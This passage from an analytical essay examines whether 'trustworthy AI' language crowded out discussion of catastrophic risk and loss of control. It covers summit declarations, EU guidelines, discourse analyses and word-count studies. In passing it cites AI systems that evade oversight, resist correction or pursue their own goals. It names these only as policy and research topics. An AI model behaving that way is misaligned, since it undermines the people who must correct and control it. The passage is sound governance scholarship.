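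The OECD and the British institute organised a panel on thresholds at the Paris summit. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* presents the panel as a continuation of the work begun in Seoul. Specialists therefore continued to discuss severe risks in Paris, but the summit's political statement included nothing from that discussion.

### New Delhi and after

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The United States and Britain endorsed its declaration, which is mainly about access to AI, skills, economic growth and social benefits. Its passage on trust calls for secure, trustworthy and robust AI and describes voluntary industry measures favourably. It does not name loss of control or catastrophic harm.

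The OECD used the occasion to release guidance for companies on "responsible AI". AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from the Australian office that promotes such guidance, calls it the most comprehensive available on managing AI risks. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) was disappointed because it had expected concrete actions against particular harms to workers. TUAC's *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* says the guidance explicitly takes a "risk-agnostic approach". Such an approach may not tell companies what to do about specific risks, such as unfair dismissal or a model that evades oversight.

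Researchers continued to combine the two vocabularies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, has the phrase "trustworthy, reliable and secure AI ecosystem" in its subtitle and a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. It sets research priorities and is not a declaration by governments, so nobody had to remove a topic to get a head of state to sign it.

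| Text | Leading theme | Trust words | Catastrophic or control risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Safety | Human-centric, trustworthy, responsible | Both |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Human-centric | Severe misuse; evasion of human oversight |
| Paris, 2025 | Inclusion and sustainability | Ethical, trustworthy | Neither |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Impact | Trustworthy | Neither |
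| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Safety research | Trustworthy | Loss of control |

### Whether trust words crowded out safety

The texts of 2023 and early 2024 are hard to reconcile with the idea that trust language crowds out safety language. The Bletchley Declaration used trust terms freely and discussed catastrophe and control more than any earlier joint text. In the same week, the US president signed an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and six months later the OECD added its override clause. But ChatGPT and its successors had alarmed governments in 2023, and that alarm could have hidden a weaker crowding-out effect. The evidence rules out only the claim that the two vocabularies cannot appear in the same text.

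The Paris declaration is better evidence that "trustworthy AI" displaced "AI safety", because it kept the word "trustworthy" and dropped loss of control. But the Bletchley declaration had also used "trustworthy", so the word's presence does not explain the change. The newly prominent themes in Paris were inclusion, sustainability and access. The replacement terms were "opportunity" and "innovation" in the United States, "security" in Britain and "impact" in India. The British change is evidence against displacement, because it dropped bias as a topic, which is typical of trustworthy AI, while work on catastrophic misuse and alignment continued.

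These documents are evidence of what governments were willing to sign. As in the EU's expert group, a single objection may be enough to remove a sentence. But a government can easily accept a strong sentence if no duty follows from it. OECD recommendations carry an expectation that countries will do their best to follow them, and summit declarations carry a weaker expectation.

The promises made in Seoul to set risk thresholds were not binding. Ministers had hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but the Paris statement contained none. Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul to define unacceptable risks, and the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have published safety frameworks with thresholds. The companies chose those thresholds themselves, and no summit text obliges them to keep to them.

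## What discourse analysts found in close readings

Discourse analysts study how the wording of a final text frames a problem, whom it makes responsible and what it leaves out. Several researchers have read the EU's texts on trustworthy AI this way, and most conclude that the vocabulary obscures conflicts over rights, profit or political power. None set out to learn whether it also obscures the danger of losing control of AI.

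### How to analyse a sentence

A single clause from the expert group's 2019 guidelines can illustrate the method. The group explains that trustworthy AI must be robust because "even with good intentions, AI systems can cause unintentional harm". An analyst would ask four questions about it:

1. Who acts? The subject of the clause is "AI systems". Someone must have the good intentions, but the group does not name any developers, buyers or managers.
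2. What counts as the problem? Harm that nobody intended. The proposed remedy is robustness, so the problem looks like one for engineers.
3. What does the writer take for granted? That the people involved mean well, and that they will build and use the systems.
4. What does the writer leave out? Harm that someone foresees and accepts, for example when an employer buys software knowing that it will put staff under constant surveillance. The clause also doesn't mention who suffers the harm, or the option of not building the system.

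The analyst can check these answers by rewriting the clause or comparing it with earlier versions. "Companies can foresee some of the harm their AI systems cause" is on the same subject but makes companies responsible. Stix (2022), in *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, quotes the December 2018 draft, in which "a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm". The cause in that draft is people's lack of skill, which more skill would cure, while in the final text it is the systems themselves.

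The group may have made this change for style, and one clause is weak evidence. An analyst has to show that the same pattern recurs throughout the document and look for passages that don't fit it. For example, the guidelines also require AI systems to resist attack, so the group did consider people who mean harm.

### A word that rival groups can share

In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) call "trustworthy AI" an "empty signifier", meaning a term broad enough for rival groups to unite behind. They take the idea from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau and illustrate it with the word "sustainability". People who believe in green growth take sustainability to mean energy-saving technology, while people who want the economy to shrink take it to mean using much less energy. The two groups can campaign together as long as nobody specifies which meaning they intend,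 so the word stays vague.

Such alliances usually have a leading member. Laclau calls it "hegemony" when one group's interests pass as everyone's. If a government spends its whole sustainability budget on new technology and the public sees this as common sense, the supporters of green growth have achieved hegemony over their allies.

Stamboliev and Christiaens, both philosophers, apply this to the guidelines and to the policy recommendations that the expert group published a few months later. They match each component of trustworthy AI with a group of people. Legal experts stand for "lawful", ethicists for "ethical", and industry with its engineers for "robust". All of them can support trustworthy AI while thinking mainly of their own component. Stamboliev and Christiaens conclude that industry leads the alliance, and they give three reasons:

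- Ethics comes after innovation. The group wants "to best support AI development, deployment and use" and hopes that trustworthiness will give European producers a competitive advantage. Ethics works like a fire extinguisher, which people fetch once something is burning.
- The guidelines discuss conflicts between ethical principles but not between ethics and profit. When Amazon's hiring software turned out to be biased against women, fairness was in conflict with the wish to screen CVs cheaply, not with another ethical principle.
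- The checklist addresses managers. It asks whether "you" have assessed the data in "your data sets", a question that makes no sense to a job applicant whom the software has rejected.

The point about the checklist is the most convincing, because any reader can read the questions and consider who could answer them. The claim about priorities is weaker. Stamboliev and Christiaens write that whether to pursue AI projects at all was not open for discussion, but under the guidelines, developers should not proceed where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

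The match between components and groups is also doubtful, because the guidelines list "lawful", "ethical" and "robust" as conditions that AI must meet. Stix explains that the seven requirements, which include "technical robustness and safety", spell out the ethical component. If robustness is assigned to industry, a demand for stricter safety counts as support for industry, even when it comes from someone who thinks the companies are reckless. The scheme has no place for such critics. Stamboliev and Christiaens describe their work as a partial reading, limited to the tension between ethics and industry.

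Talib reads the same two documents with a method based on the discourse analyst Phil Graham's work, which treats discourse analysis as the study of valuation. The analyst sorts expressions by the kind of value they convey. If a text recommends trustworthiness because it protects people and also because it sells products, the analyst records both and asks which kind of value the argument mainly relies on. Talib connects the documents' ethical claims with neo-liberalism, roughly the belief that markets and competition should organise society. But the approach already assumes that economic policy consists of such values and that neo-liberalism advances through them. An analyst who assumes this is likely to find neo-liberal values in almost any document about industry.

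### What happened when the Commission proposed a law

If the vagueness of "trustworthy AI" holds an alliance together, the allies should start to disagree when someone has to say specifically what the term means. Evers, in *Talking Past Each Other?* (2024), tests something close to this by comparing public texts by the European Commission, Google and Microsoft from 2017 to June 2023. Evers asks whether the three use the same words and, separately, whether they mean the same things by them.

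While AI ethics was voluntary, the Commission and the companies used closely matching words. All three had principles on safety, privacy, accountability and fairness, and all discussed transparency, although Google did not list it as a separate principle. The meanings mostly matched too, partly because the companies wrote in such general terms that disagreements were hard to find. One small difference concerned fairness. The expert group's guidelines, which Evers counts among the Commission's texts, mentioned unfair competition and opaque markets as sources of harm, and the companies did not.

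The disagreements became public after the Commission announced in 2020 that it wanted binding rules and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would have given authorities full access to the data that companies used to train and test their systems, and in some cases to the source code. Google and Microsoft both objected, citing privacy, security and trade secrets. The proposal also required data sets to be "free of errors and complete", which Google called "a level of perfection that is not technically feasible". Microsoft preferred rules about results, such as a requirement that a system work about equally well for different demographic groups.

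Evers concludes that the prospect of legislation exposed hidden political conflict. That is plausible, though the study covers only two companies and, as Evers says, cannot establish cause. Companies also have to be more specific when they comment on a specific legal text, so these two may have seemed to agree with the Commission before 2020 only because nobody had yet asked them a precise question.

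Evers analysed only transparency and fairness in detail. Safety was also on the list of shared principles, but Evers left it out because it overlaps with other policy areas, such as cybersecurity law. This was a sensible limit for a single researcher, but it means that nobody in this group of studies has checked whether the Commission, Google and Microsoft meant the same thing by "safety".

### Trust as a European trademark

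Other analysts focus more on what the Commission used the words for than on alliances. *Artificial intelligence and European identity*, published in 2023, covers nine strategy documents, 71 speeches and 67 press releases from April 2018 to May 2021. It uses a coding scheme drawn up in advance to mark passages that connect AI with European history, European values or the purposes of the EU, then groups them into recurring arguments, or "frames".

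The most common frames were positive. The Commission presented AI as a way to treat cancer, limit climate change and keep Europe prosperous. It also presented leadership in AI as a European tradition. In 2018 Mariya Gabriel, then a commissioner, said that industrial revolutions had spread from Europe to the rest of the world. The study criticizes the Commission for not mentioning that those revolutions also brought exploitation, pollution and war.

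The Commission used "trustworthy" and "human-centric" extremely often but seldom connected them with any particular European value. The study calls them "plastic words", which sound good and have little content. The Commission said in 2019 that human-centric AI would be "a distinctive trademark for Europe", yet it also looked for partners with the same approach in Japan, Canada and Australia. The researchers had expected the Commission to define European AI mainly by contrast with American and Chinese AI, but they found less of this.

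The study discusses dangers to fundamental rights, to democracy and to Europe's independence from foreign technology. Safety is not one of its frames, although its nine strategy documents include the Commission's 2020 report on safety and liability. This is partly a result of the method, since a coder looking for European identity has no reason to mark a passage about accidents. Many of the press releases were also about other subjects, such as satellite navigation or business loans, and would not be expected to discuss the risks of AI.

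Bareis, in *The trustification of AI* (2024), raises the more basic objection that EU regulation relies heavily on trust but never defines it. Bareis finds the reasoning circular, since EU documents seem to treat AI as trustworthy simply because the EU has regulated it. The article proposes examining four things instead: how users relate to AI that seems human, the network of people and companies behind each system, the regulators, and the stories people tell about AI. Users cannot inspect the network themselves, so they depend on regulators. But regulators are under pressure from companies that spent more than €97 million a year lobbying EU institutions, according to a 2021 count Bareis cites.

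Bareis offers a conceptual scheme with examples rather than an analysis of a fixed set of texts, so another researcher could not repeat the reading and compare results. Stix also disagrees with Bareis about the definition, arguing that the EU defined "trustworthy AI" very clearly and that, as of 2022, it was the only government body to have tied its preferred term to identifiable, verifiable requirements. Bareis asks what trust is, while Stix asks what a system must do to earn the label. A company filling in a checklist needs only the answer to Stix's question, though people can still argue about how much of a listed requirement, such as fairness, is enough.

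According to Stix, the meaning of "trustworthy AI" became vague as other governments copied the term. The G20's 2019 principles refer to trustworthy AI without defining it. In their joint Pittsburgh statement of 2021, the EU and the United States cited the OECD's principles rather than the EU's own guidelines. The US order of December 2020 has the term in its title but does not explain it. Stix also lists five meanings that people confuse, including that a technology works safely, that it deserves trust, and that its users merely feel they can trust it, as they might with a dangerous but well-advertised product.

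Stix's account of the United States needs correcting, because the 2016 US research plan called for AI systems to be "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy". Stix reviewed that plan and other US documents from before December 2018, and reports that none of them used a variation of "trustworthy AI". But Stix also says that a presidential order of February 2019 came close to the term by using a very similar phrase, and by that standard the 2016 plan came close too. Stix admits that it is difficult to say whether US officials took the term from the EU. American computer scientists, who had been writing about trustworthy systems for years, are at least as likely a source.

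### How close the studies come to loss of control

| Study | Material | What the wording obscures | Nearest approach to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamboliev and Christiaens | Expert group's guidelines and policy recommendations, 2019 | Conflict between ethics and profit | Robustness, treated as an industry demand |
| Talib | The same two documents | Economic values behind ethical claims | Not among the stated subjects |
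| Evers | Commission, Google and Microsoft, 2017–2023 | Disagreement about regulation and business models | Safety as a shared principle, not analysed |
| *Artificial intelligence and European identity* | Commission documents, speeches and press releases, 2018–2021 | Threats to rights and democracy | Dependence on foreign technology |
| Bareis | EU policy texts and research literature | Unequal power and industry lobbying | The phrase itself, in another sense |
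| Stix | EU, US and international policy documents | The EU's original requirements | Safety research behind "beneficial AI" |

Bareis uses "the loss of control" to describe what happens when a person confides in a chatbot and becomes emotionally vulnerable. Bareis's example is ELIZA, a very simple program from 1966 that turned users' statements into questions. Users responded with intimate confessions. A researcher who searched for the phrase would count this passage, even though ELIZA itself was entirely under control.

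Stix comes closest to a history of how safety vocabulary was displaced. The term "beneficial AI" became known through the 2017 Asilomar conference, whose principles 5,720 people signed, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers. Stix connects the term with technical safety research and concern for the long-term future. Others later used it for any AI that was good for society or the environment. Wide use made the safety term lose its specific meaning, much as it did with "trustworthy AI". But researchers had promoted "beneficial AI" more than governments had, so officials had little such safety vocabulary to give up.

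Most of these studies therefore found that the language of trust obscured rights, power or democracy, rather than catastrophic risk. This isn't evidence that catastrophic risk was treated well, because researchers who don't look for a topic won't notice that it is missing. An analyst of the guidelines' short passage on long-term concerns could have asked who considered such scenarios unrealistic, and why the group reported these doubts but not other people's reasons for worrying. Stamboliev and Christiaens read the guidelines closely but did not discuss this passage.

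### The charge that safety talk hides present harms

Some researchers make the opposite complaint, that talk of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) crowds out discussion of harms that people already suffer. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) studies "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of the future that influence laws and budgets. It compares one text from each of three camps. The safety institute MIRI warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) puts the needs of marginalised communities first and defends the right not to build harmful systems.

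In discussing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that a vision of the future also determines which remedies seem reasonable. If the main danger is extinction, governments will look for a remedy on the same scale, such as an international "off switch" for AI development, and leave the decisions to a few technical experts. Someone who has lost welfare benefits because of faulty software needs a complaints office and compensation, and neither is part of that plan. Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same problem in the computing threshold of the US executive order of October 2023. A small model that discriminates against job applicants would be far below it.

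Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons and may mislead the public about what the field does. It may also create resistance, because people who think predictions of extinction are absurd might reject safety rules that would prevent ordinary accidents. Engineers have made aircraft, medicines and nuclear power safer over decades without starting from the risk of human extinction, and policymakers could apply much of what those engineers learned to AI.

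Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. Judging by their results, AI safety is mainly a branch of engineering. The largest group of papers was about "noise and outliers", for example image classifiers that fail on blurred pictures. The smallest was about "undesirable behavior", which included systems that rewrite their own code, systems that resist correction, and the few papers directly about existential risk.

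The result depends partly on the search. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers containing words that began with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the usual term for methods that cope with noisy data. They later removed papers that gave no safety reason for the work, which reduces the problem but probably does not eliminate it. Their search ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and online forums, where much of the work on extreme risks first appears, as they acknowledge. They also say they do not want to diminish the importance of existential risk. Their review is good evidence that a large body of ordinary safety research exists, but it can't show that talk of extinction took money or attention away from that research.

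Researchers who study catastrophic risk have a strong reply to the demand that governments concentrate on observable harms. They argue that some disasters give no usable warning, so a government that waits for evidence will act too late. Oldenburg and Papyshev report this argument fairly, citing Dafoe, Maas and others. MIRI adds that humanity would have no second chance after losing control of a superintelligent system. Oldenburg and Papyshev respond with the example of nuclear power, where the US regulator revised its rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima and also calculated the probability of accidents that had not happened. They concede that the comparison may fail, because regulators were able to learn from both accidents. The example also partly supports the researchers on catastrophic risk, who want governments to estimate the probability of AI accidents that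 have never occurred.

Catastrophic-risk researchers can also deny that the two kinds of work compete. The kind of research Nick Bostrom proposed to the White House in 2016, such as how to halt a system in an emergency, would also be useful for present systems. Corrigibility, which means letting people correct or shut down a system, is important in a warehouse robot as well as in a much more capable successor. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh themselves conclude that the usual division between near-term and long-term problems is too simple.

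The policy documents give mixed support to the complaint that the word "safety" shifts attention from present harms to catastrophe. The Bletchley Declaration covered both, and the EU kept working on a law about discrimination and other present harms throughout 2023, when warnings of extinction were in the news. Britain's AI institute fits the complaint better, because in 2025 it stopped focusing on bias but kept its focus on catastrophic misuse. However, it dropped "safety" from its name at the same time, so the change can't easily be blamed on that word.

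### What a close reader can establish

A close reader can establish facts about a text that a summary would miss, such as whom a checklist addresses, which conflicts an author admits, or whether the author defines a word before relying on it. Other people can check these findings against the text. It is much harder to learn from the text why the authors chose their words or what effect the words had. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how the visions they describe reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out.

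More seriously, analysts tend to find what their theories lead them to expect. Stamboliev and Christiaens start from a theory in which society consists of conflicts that no discussion can settle, and they find such a conflict beneath the group's consensus. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three of their camps are "deterministic", meaning that they treat the future as fixed. But Andreessen explicitly rejects technological determinism, and DAIR insists that people can refuse to build a technology. MIRI predicts disaster unless governments act, a warning that would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. If writers count as determinists even when they deny that the future is fixed, it is hard to imagine a text that would have led to a different conclusion.

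One precaution that helps is choosing documents and categories by stated rules, as *Artificial intelligence and European identity* did. This may be why the paper could report a result that contradicted its expectations. Evers worked alone and names the lack of a second person to check the themes as a limitation. For loss of control, a fair test would have two people with different views of the danger code the same documents independently, using questions agreed on beforehand, such as whether a text describes how control could fail, who would notice and what that person should do.

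Without such a procedure, the interpretation depends largely on the reader. A critic of corporate power will see the group's remark about good intentions and unintentional harm as an excuse for companies. A safety researcher may see room in it for the warning about self-improving AI that the group cut from its draft. The words fit both readings, and only evidence from outside the text, such as meeting minutes, could show which kind of harm the group meant.

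## What word counts and topic models show

Software can count words or group sentences in hundreds of documents by one fixed procedure, which no close reader can do. Published counts show that "trustworthy AI" spread through EU documents after 2018 without a matching fall in "safe AI". But nobody has counted passages about loss of control across the years in which the vocabulary changed, so the counts can't be used to determine whether trust language displaced discussion of it.

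### How the two methods work

A frequency count records how often a word appears. Longer documents contain more of almost every word, so analysts divide the count by the document's length and report a rate, such as occurrences per 10,000 words. Even a rate can mislead. This table uses invented figures for a draft of 20,000 words and a final version of 30,000.

| Invented figures | Draft: count | Draft: per 10,000 words | Final: count | Final: per 10,000 words |
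|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uses of "safety" | 40 | 20 | 90 | 30 |
| "Health and safety" | 10 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Other uses of "safety" | 30 | 15 | 30 | 10 |

The raw count of "safety" more than doubles and its rate rises by half, but the whole increase comes from the phrase "health and safety". Other uses stay at 30 in a longer text, so their rate falls by a third. An analyst who counted only the word "safety" would report growing attention to safety, even if the draft's other uses were about losing control of AI and some of them had been cut.

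A topic model groups passages by similarity of meaning. BERTopic, a common one, works roughly like this:

1. The analyst splits the documents into short passages, such as sentences.
2. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The software gathers sentences with similar numbers into clusters.
4. It lists the words that are frequent in each cluster and rare in the others.
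5. People read the lists and give each cluster a name.

"Operators need a stop button" and "a person must be able to switch the system off" share almost no words, but they would probably land in the same cluster. The method can therefore find a topic even when the analyst did not think to search for the words used. But it needs several similar sentences to form a cluster, so it could miss long-term risk in the EU guidelines of 2019, which have only a short paragraph and a footnote on the subject. Naming the clusters is also a matter of judgment. If a cluster's main words are "safety", "risk" and "prevent", one person might call it product safety and another AI safety.

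### Topics in EU policy from 2019 to 2025

*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to eight EU documents. Four are by the expert group and date from 2019 and 2020. The others are the AI Act and three texts from 2025 that explain how to apply it, including a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The software produced 227 clusters, about 14% of which were too incoherent to interpret. Two of the researchers named the rest independently and then agreed on 100 themes. A legal researcher also coded the AI Act and the ethics guidelines by hand to check the software's results.

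The early documents were mainly about ethical AI, data governance and risks to vulnerable groups. From the AI Act onwards, the leading themes were enforcement, documentation and risk assessment. Environmental impact and the future of work, both part of the wider trustworthy AI agenda, received less attention after the Act.

"Safety and security" is a key theme of the 2019 guidelines, the 2020 self-assessment list and the 2025 code of practice. The label covers fall-back plans for ordinary products in the guidelines, but a whole chapter on general-purpose models in the code. Golpayegani and colleagues do not list loss of control as a key theme. The closest themes they list are "oversight" and "human intervention".

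The change from ethics to enforcement is hard to interpret because all the early documents are advice and all the later ones are law or official guidance. That difference in genre would produce much the same result even if priorities had not changed. Document length is also a problem, since the AI Act and the guidance on prohibited practices account for 132 of the 227 clusters.

Nizza's comparison in *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* (2025) has a similar weakness. It compares the AI Act with four US executive orders from 2025 using TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words found in fewer of the texts. The most distinctive words included "high-risk", "compliance" and "provider" for the AI Act, and "policy", "national" and "leadership" for the orders. Nizza's summary lists neither "safe" nor "trustworthy" for either side. Nizza infers two different philosophies of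 regulation, but one of the orders is about permits for data centres and another is about exports, so their wording would be expected to differ from that of a product law like the AI Act anyway. The comparison also leaves out President Biden's 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, so it cannot show how US vocabulary changed.

*Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) studied how EU policy documents and media articles discussed risk around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The subjects it reports as prominent are cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power, education about AI, and risks that occur at scale; loss of control is not among them.

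### "Safe AI" beside "trustworthy AI"

The most direct test of displacement is Deoda and Natani's *Tracing the Moving Target* (2026). They searched EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of legal documents, for 15 phrases and collected more than 500 documents dated from January 2018 to 9 April 2025. "Trustworthy AI" appeared in 149 of them, "human-centric AI" in 65, "AI regulation" in 60 and "ethical AI" in 53. Use of "trustworthy AI" peaked in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act.

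"Safe AI" became a regular phrase while "trustworthy AI" was spreading, appearing in a small, steady number of documents every year from 2019. If "trustworthy AI" had replaced it, "safe AI" should have been common early on and then declined. Deoda and Natani suggest that officials treated safety as a basic requirement that did not need promoting.

The trends for "fair AI" and "explainable AI" are more consistent with absorption into a broader term. Both were most common from about 2020 to 2022 and then levelled off or declined slightly. Deoda and Natani call this "concept consolidation", meaning that officials had begun to use "trustworthy AI" as an umbrella term for fairness and explainability. That is plausible, but they did not check whether later documents still discussed fairness under the new name.

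The search has several limits for a test of displacement:

- It covers the phrase "safe AI" but not "AI safety", "loss of control", "alignment" or "catastrophic".
- It counts documents, so one passing mention weighs as much as a hundred, and a long document has more chances to contain any phrase.
- It does not separate documents that support an idea from those that criticise it, as Deoda and Natani acknowledge.

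They also read too much into the finding that 71% of the "trustworthy AI" documents date from 2020 to 2024, which they take as a sign of concentration. Those five years make up about 69% of the period they studied, so an even spread would have given nearly the same result.

Their figures on legal force are more informative. They classed only about 15–20% of the documents containing "trustworthy AI" as actionable, a category meant for binding acts. The category also includes proposals for directives and legislative resolutions, which are not binding, so the share in law is probably lower. Officials evidently used the phrase far more to discuss policy than to write rules, so in that sense the trust vocabulary itself had weak follow-through.

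### Policy documents compared with research papers

Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024), in *Trust Issues*, compared the language of governments with that of scientists. They hand-annotated ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but none from the EU. They also searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for terms based on NIST's risk framework, and found at least one term in 322,209 papers.

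| | Most common terms |
|---|---|
| National documents | Accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security, transparency |
| Research papers | Reliability, robustness, safety, security, bias |

In 2021, "reliability" appeared in 14,812 papers and "accountability" in only 276. "Safety" was a main term in research but was not among the main terms shared by all five countries' documents, which looks like evidence that governments had neglected it.

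That result is partly due to the annotation. Safety was not among the 19 themes the researchers recorded in the policy documents, although the US order of December 2020 requires AI to be safe and Australia's principles are meant to make its use safe. Toney-Wails and colleagues also read the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term. About half of the "safety" papers used the word in NIST's sense, for systems that do not endanger life, health, property or the environment. The others used AI to make something else safer, for example in construction or medicine. A third of the 50 were about autonomous vehicles. Most of the scientists' frequent writing about safety was therefore not about losing control of AI, and the gap between them and governments is weak evidence about that danger.

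In the introduction to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024) complain that the EU's terms for its goal "keep changing" and "remain largely undefined". This remark is about a few Commission papers and is not a result of their literature review, which covers 254 research papers from 2020 and 2021. Stix, by contrast, thinks the EU had defined "trustworthy AI" unusually clearly. Both can be right, because Stix relies on the expert group's guidelines, which set out seven requirements, while Göllner and her co-authors discuss Commission texts that often used the term without repeating those requirements.

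The review by Göllner and colleagues contains a small example of absorption. Safety was one of eight terms shared by definitions of responsible, trustworthy, ethical and human-centred AI. To shorten the list, the researchers grouped the eight under ethics, security, privacy and explainability, which unintentionally left safety out of their final definition of responsible AI. They had also excluded papers on robotics and autonomous driving, where much of the work on product safety takes place.

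### The guidelines of 2019 as a starting point

The best-known early survey, *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), found a similar pattern. It coded 84 sets of principles and guidelines under eleven ethical principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60. Trust appeared in only 28, so it was a minority theme in AI ethics worldwide when the EU and the OECD adopted it.

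The results do not list safety separately, because the researchers coded it under non-maleficence together with security, protection, precaution and bodily integrity. The summary table also does not show that the 84 documents include two that discuss self-improving AI, the Asilomar principles and the US research plan of 2016.

Another survey, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), looked for omissions and reported that none of the guidelines it reviewed discussed malevolent general AI or existential threats. This isn't true of all ethics guidelines, since the Asilomar principles discuss existential risks. But it supports the view that such texts already rarely covered the topic, so coverage could not have declined much afterwards.

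### Separating product safety from loss of control

None of these studies separates the two senses of safety. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used a language model to code 684 US federal documents, including proposed and enacted laws, from January 2020 to 20 January 2026 for 24 risks. The model recorded whether each document mentioned a risk and whether it also described detailed measures against it.

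| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | With detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9% | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 38 | 6% | 10 |

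"Lack of capability or robustness" is close to product safety, and "AI pursuing its own goals" describes one way in which people could lose control. Federal documents mentioned unreliable systems about seven times as often as AI with its own goals. They gave detailed measures in 27% of cases for unreliable systems and 26% for AI with its own goals. Officials mostly left out the second risk, but they do not seem to have covered it in less detail than others when they included it, though ten documents are too few for a firm conclusion.

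The categories still overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers misuse by people, misaligned systems and plain failure, and "loss of human agency" includes people who willingly leave decisions to software. The numbers may also be too high. MIT, whose AI Risk Initiative produced the classifications, warns that the model sometimes marks a document as covering a risk merely because it contains language about governance. Most importantly for displacement, Hung and colleagues did not code trust words, and their earliest documents date from after federal agencies had started using those words.

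A proper test would code each passage instead of each word or document, and would record:

- the harm at issue: a faulty product, loss of control, catastrophic misuse, or nothing specific
- the place of the passage: main text, annex or footnote
- what it asks for: nothing, research, a test, a duty or money
- whether "trustworthy", "human-centric" or "responsible" appears nearby

Under this scheme, the expert group's 2018 warning that self-improving AI "might lose alignment with human values" would be coded as a reference to loss of control that appears in a footnote, although the phrase contains neither "safety" nor "control". The OECD's 2024 clause on overriding systems would be harder to code, and coders would need a written rule for passages that fit both senses of safety.

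The collection of documents would have to start well before December 2018 and include successive versions of the same text. Coders should see the passages in random order and without dates, so that they can't look for the trend they expect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, took similar precautions with 3,555 research papers on AI ethics and AI safety. They found that the two fields used clearly different vocabularies, with "injustice" typical of ethics and "catastrophic" typical of safety. But "robustness" was also typical of safety, so a list of words that separates the two fields would still group passages about unreliable products with passages about loss of control.

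The coders' agreement also needs careful measurement because, when a topic is rare, a high percentage of agreement can hide frequent disagreement about which passages belong to it. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of passages on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that each coder marks 10% of passages as loss of control and they agree on 90% of all passages. In 100 passages, they would both mark the same five and disagree about ten. Chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ would be 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

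Without such a study, it is unknown whether passages on loss of control became rarer across EU and US documents after 2018, or whether any decline came after trust words had spread. The counts also do not show how often "safe AI", a phrase in steady use, refers to anything beyond reliable products.

### Where counts and close readings agree and clash

Both kinds of evidence suggest that officials used "trustworthy" loosely. Researchers who closely read the Commission's speeches and strategies found the word throughout but seldom tied to a particular value, and Deoda and Natani found it mostly outside binding law. The shift from ethics to enforcement in the topic model fits Evers's finding that the Commission, Google and Microsoft began to disagree openly once a law had been proposed.

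Word counts and close reading can lead to different conclusions about particular texts. Searching the expert group's draft and final guidelines for "safety" would turn up the word in both, but would not show that a warning about self-improving AI had been deleted. Searching the US research plans for "existential risk" would suggest growing concern in 2023, but would not show that officials had dropped some research tasks. For a single document, comparing versions gives better evidence. But close reading of the guidelines gives little basis for conclusions about EU policy as a whole, where "safe AI" kept appearing year after year.

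## What the checklists and risk frameworks measure

The policy work on trustworthy AI also led to practical tools. Companies can use these tools and the technical standards behind them to measure an AI system's errors, its unequal treatment of different groups and its vulnerability to attack. They offer little more than yes-or-no questions about keeping control of a system, such as whether it has a stop button. Tests for loss of control come mainly from AI companies, government institutes and specialist evaluators, who do not yet have much confidence in the results.

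### The EU assessment list

The expert group attached the first version of its assessment list to the April 2019 guidelines and opened it for public testing that June. More than 300 organisations had already expressed interest, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019). They could comment through an online survey until 1 December 2019, and the group planned in-depth interviews with selected companies and public bodies. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. They helped the group find out whether the questions worked in different sectors. Nobody tested whether organisations that answered the questions built safer systems, which would have required comparing them with organisations that did not.

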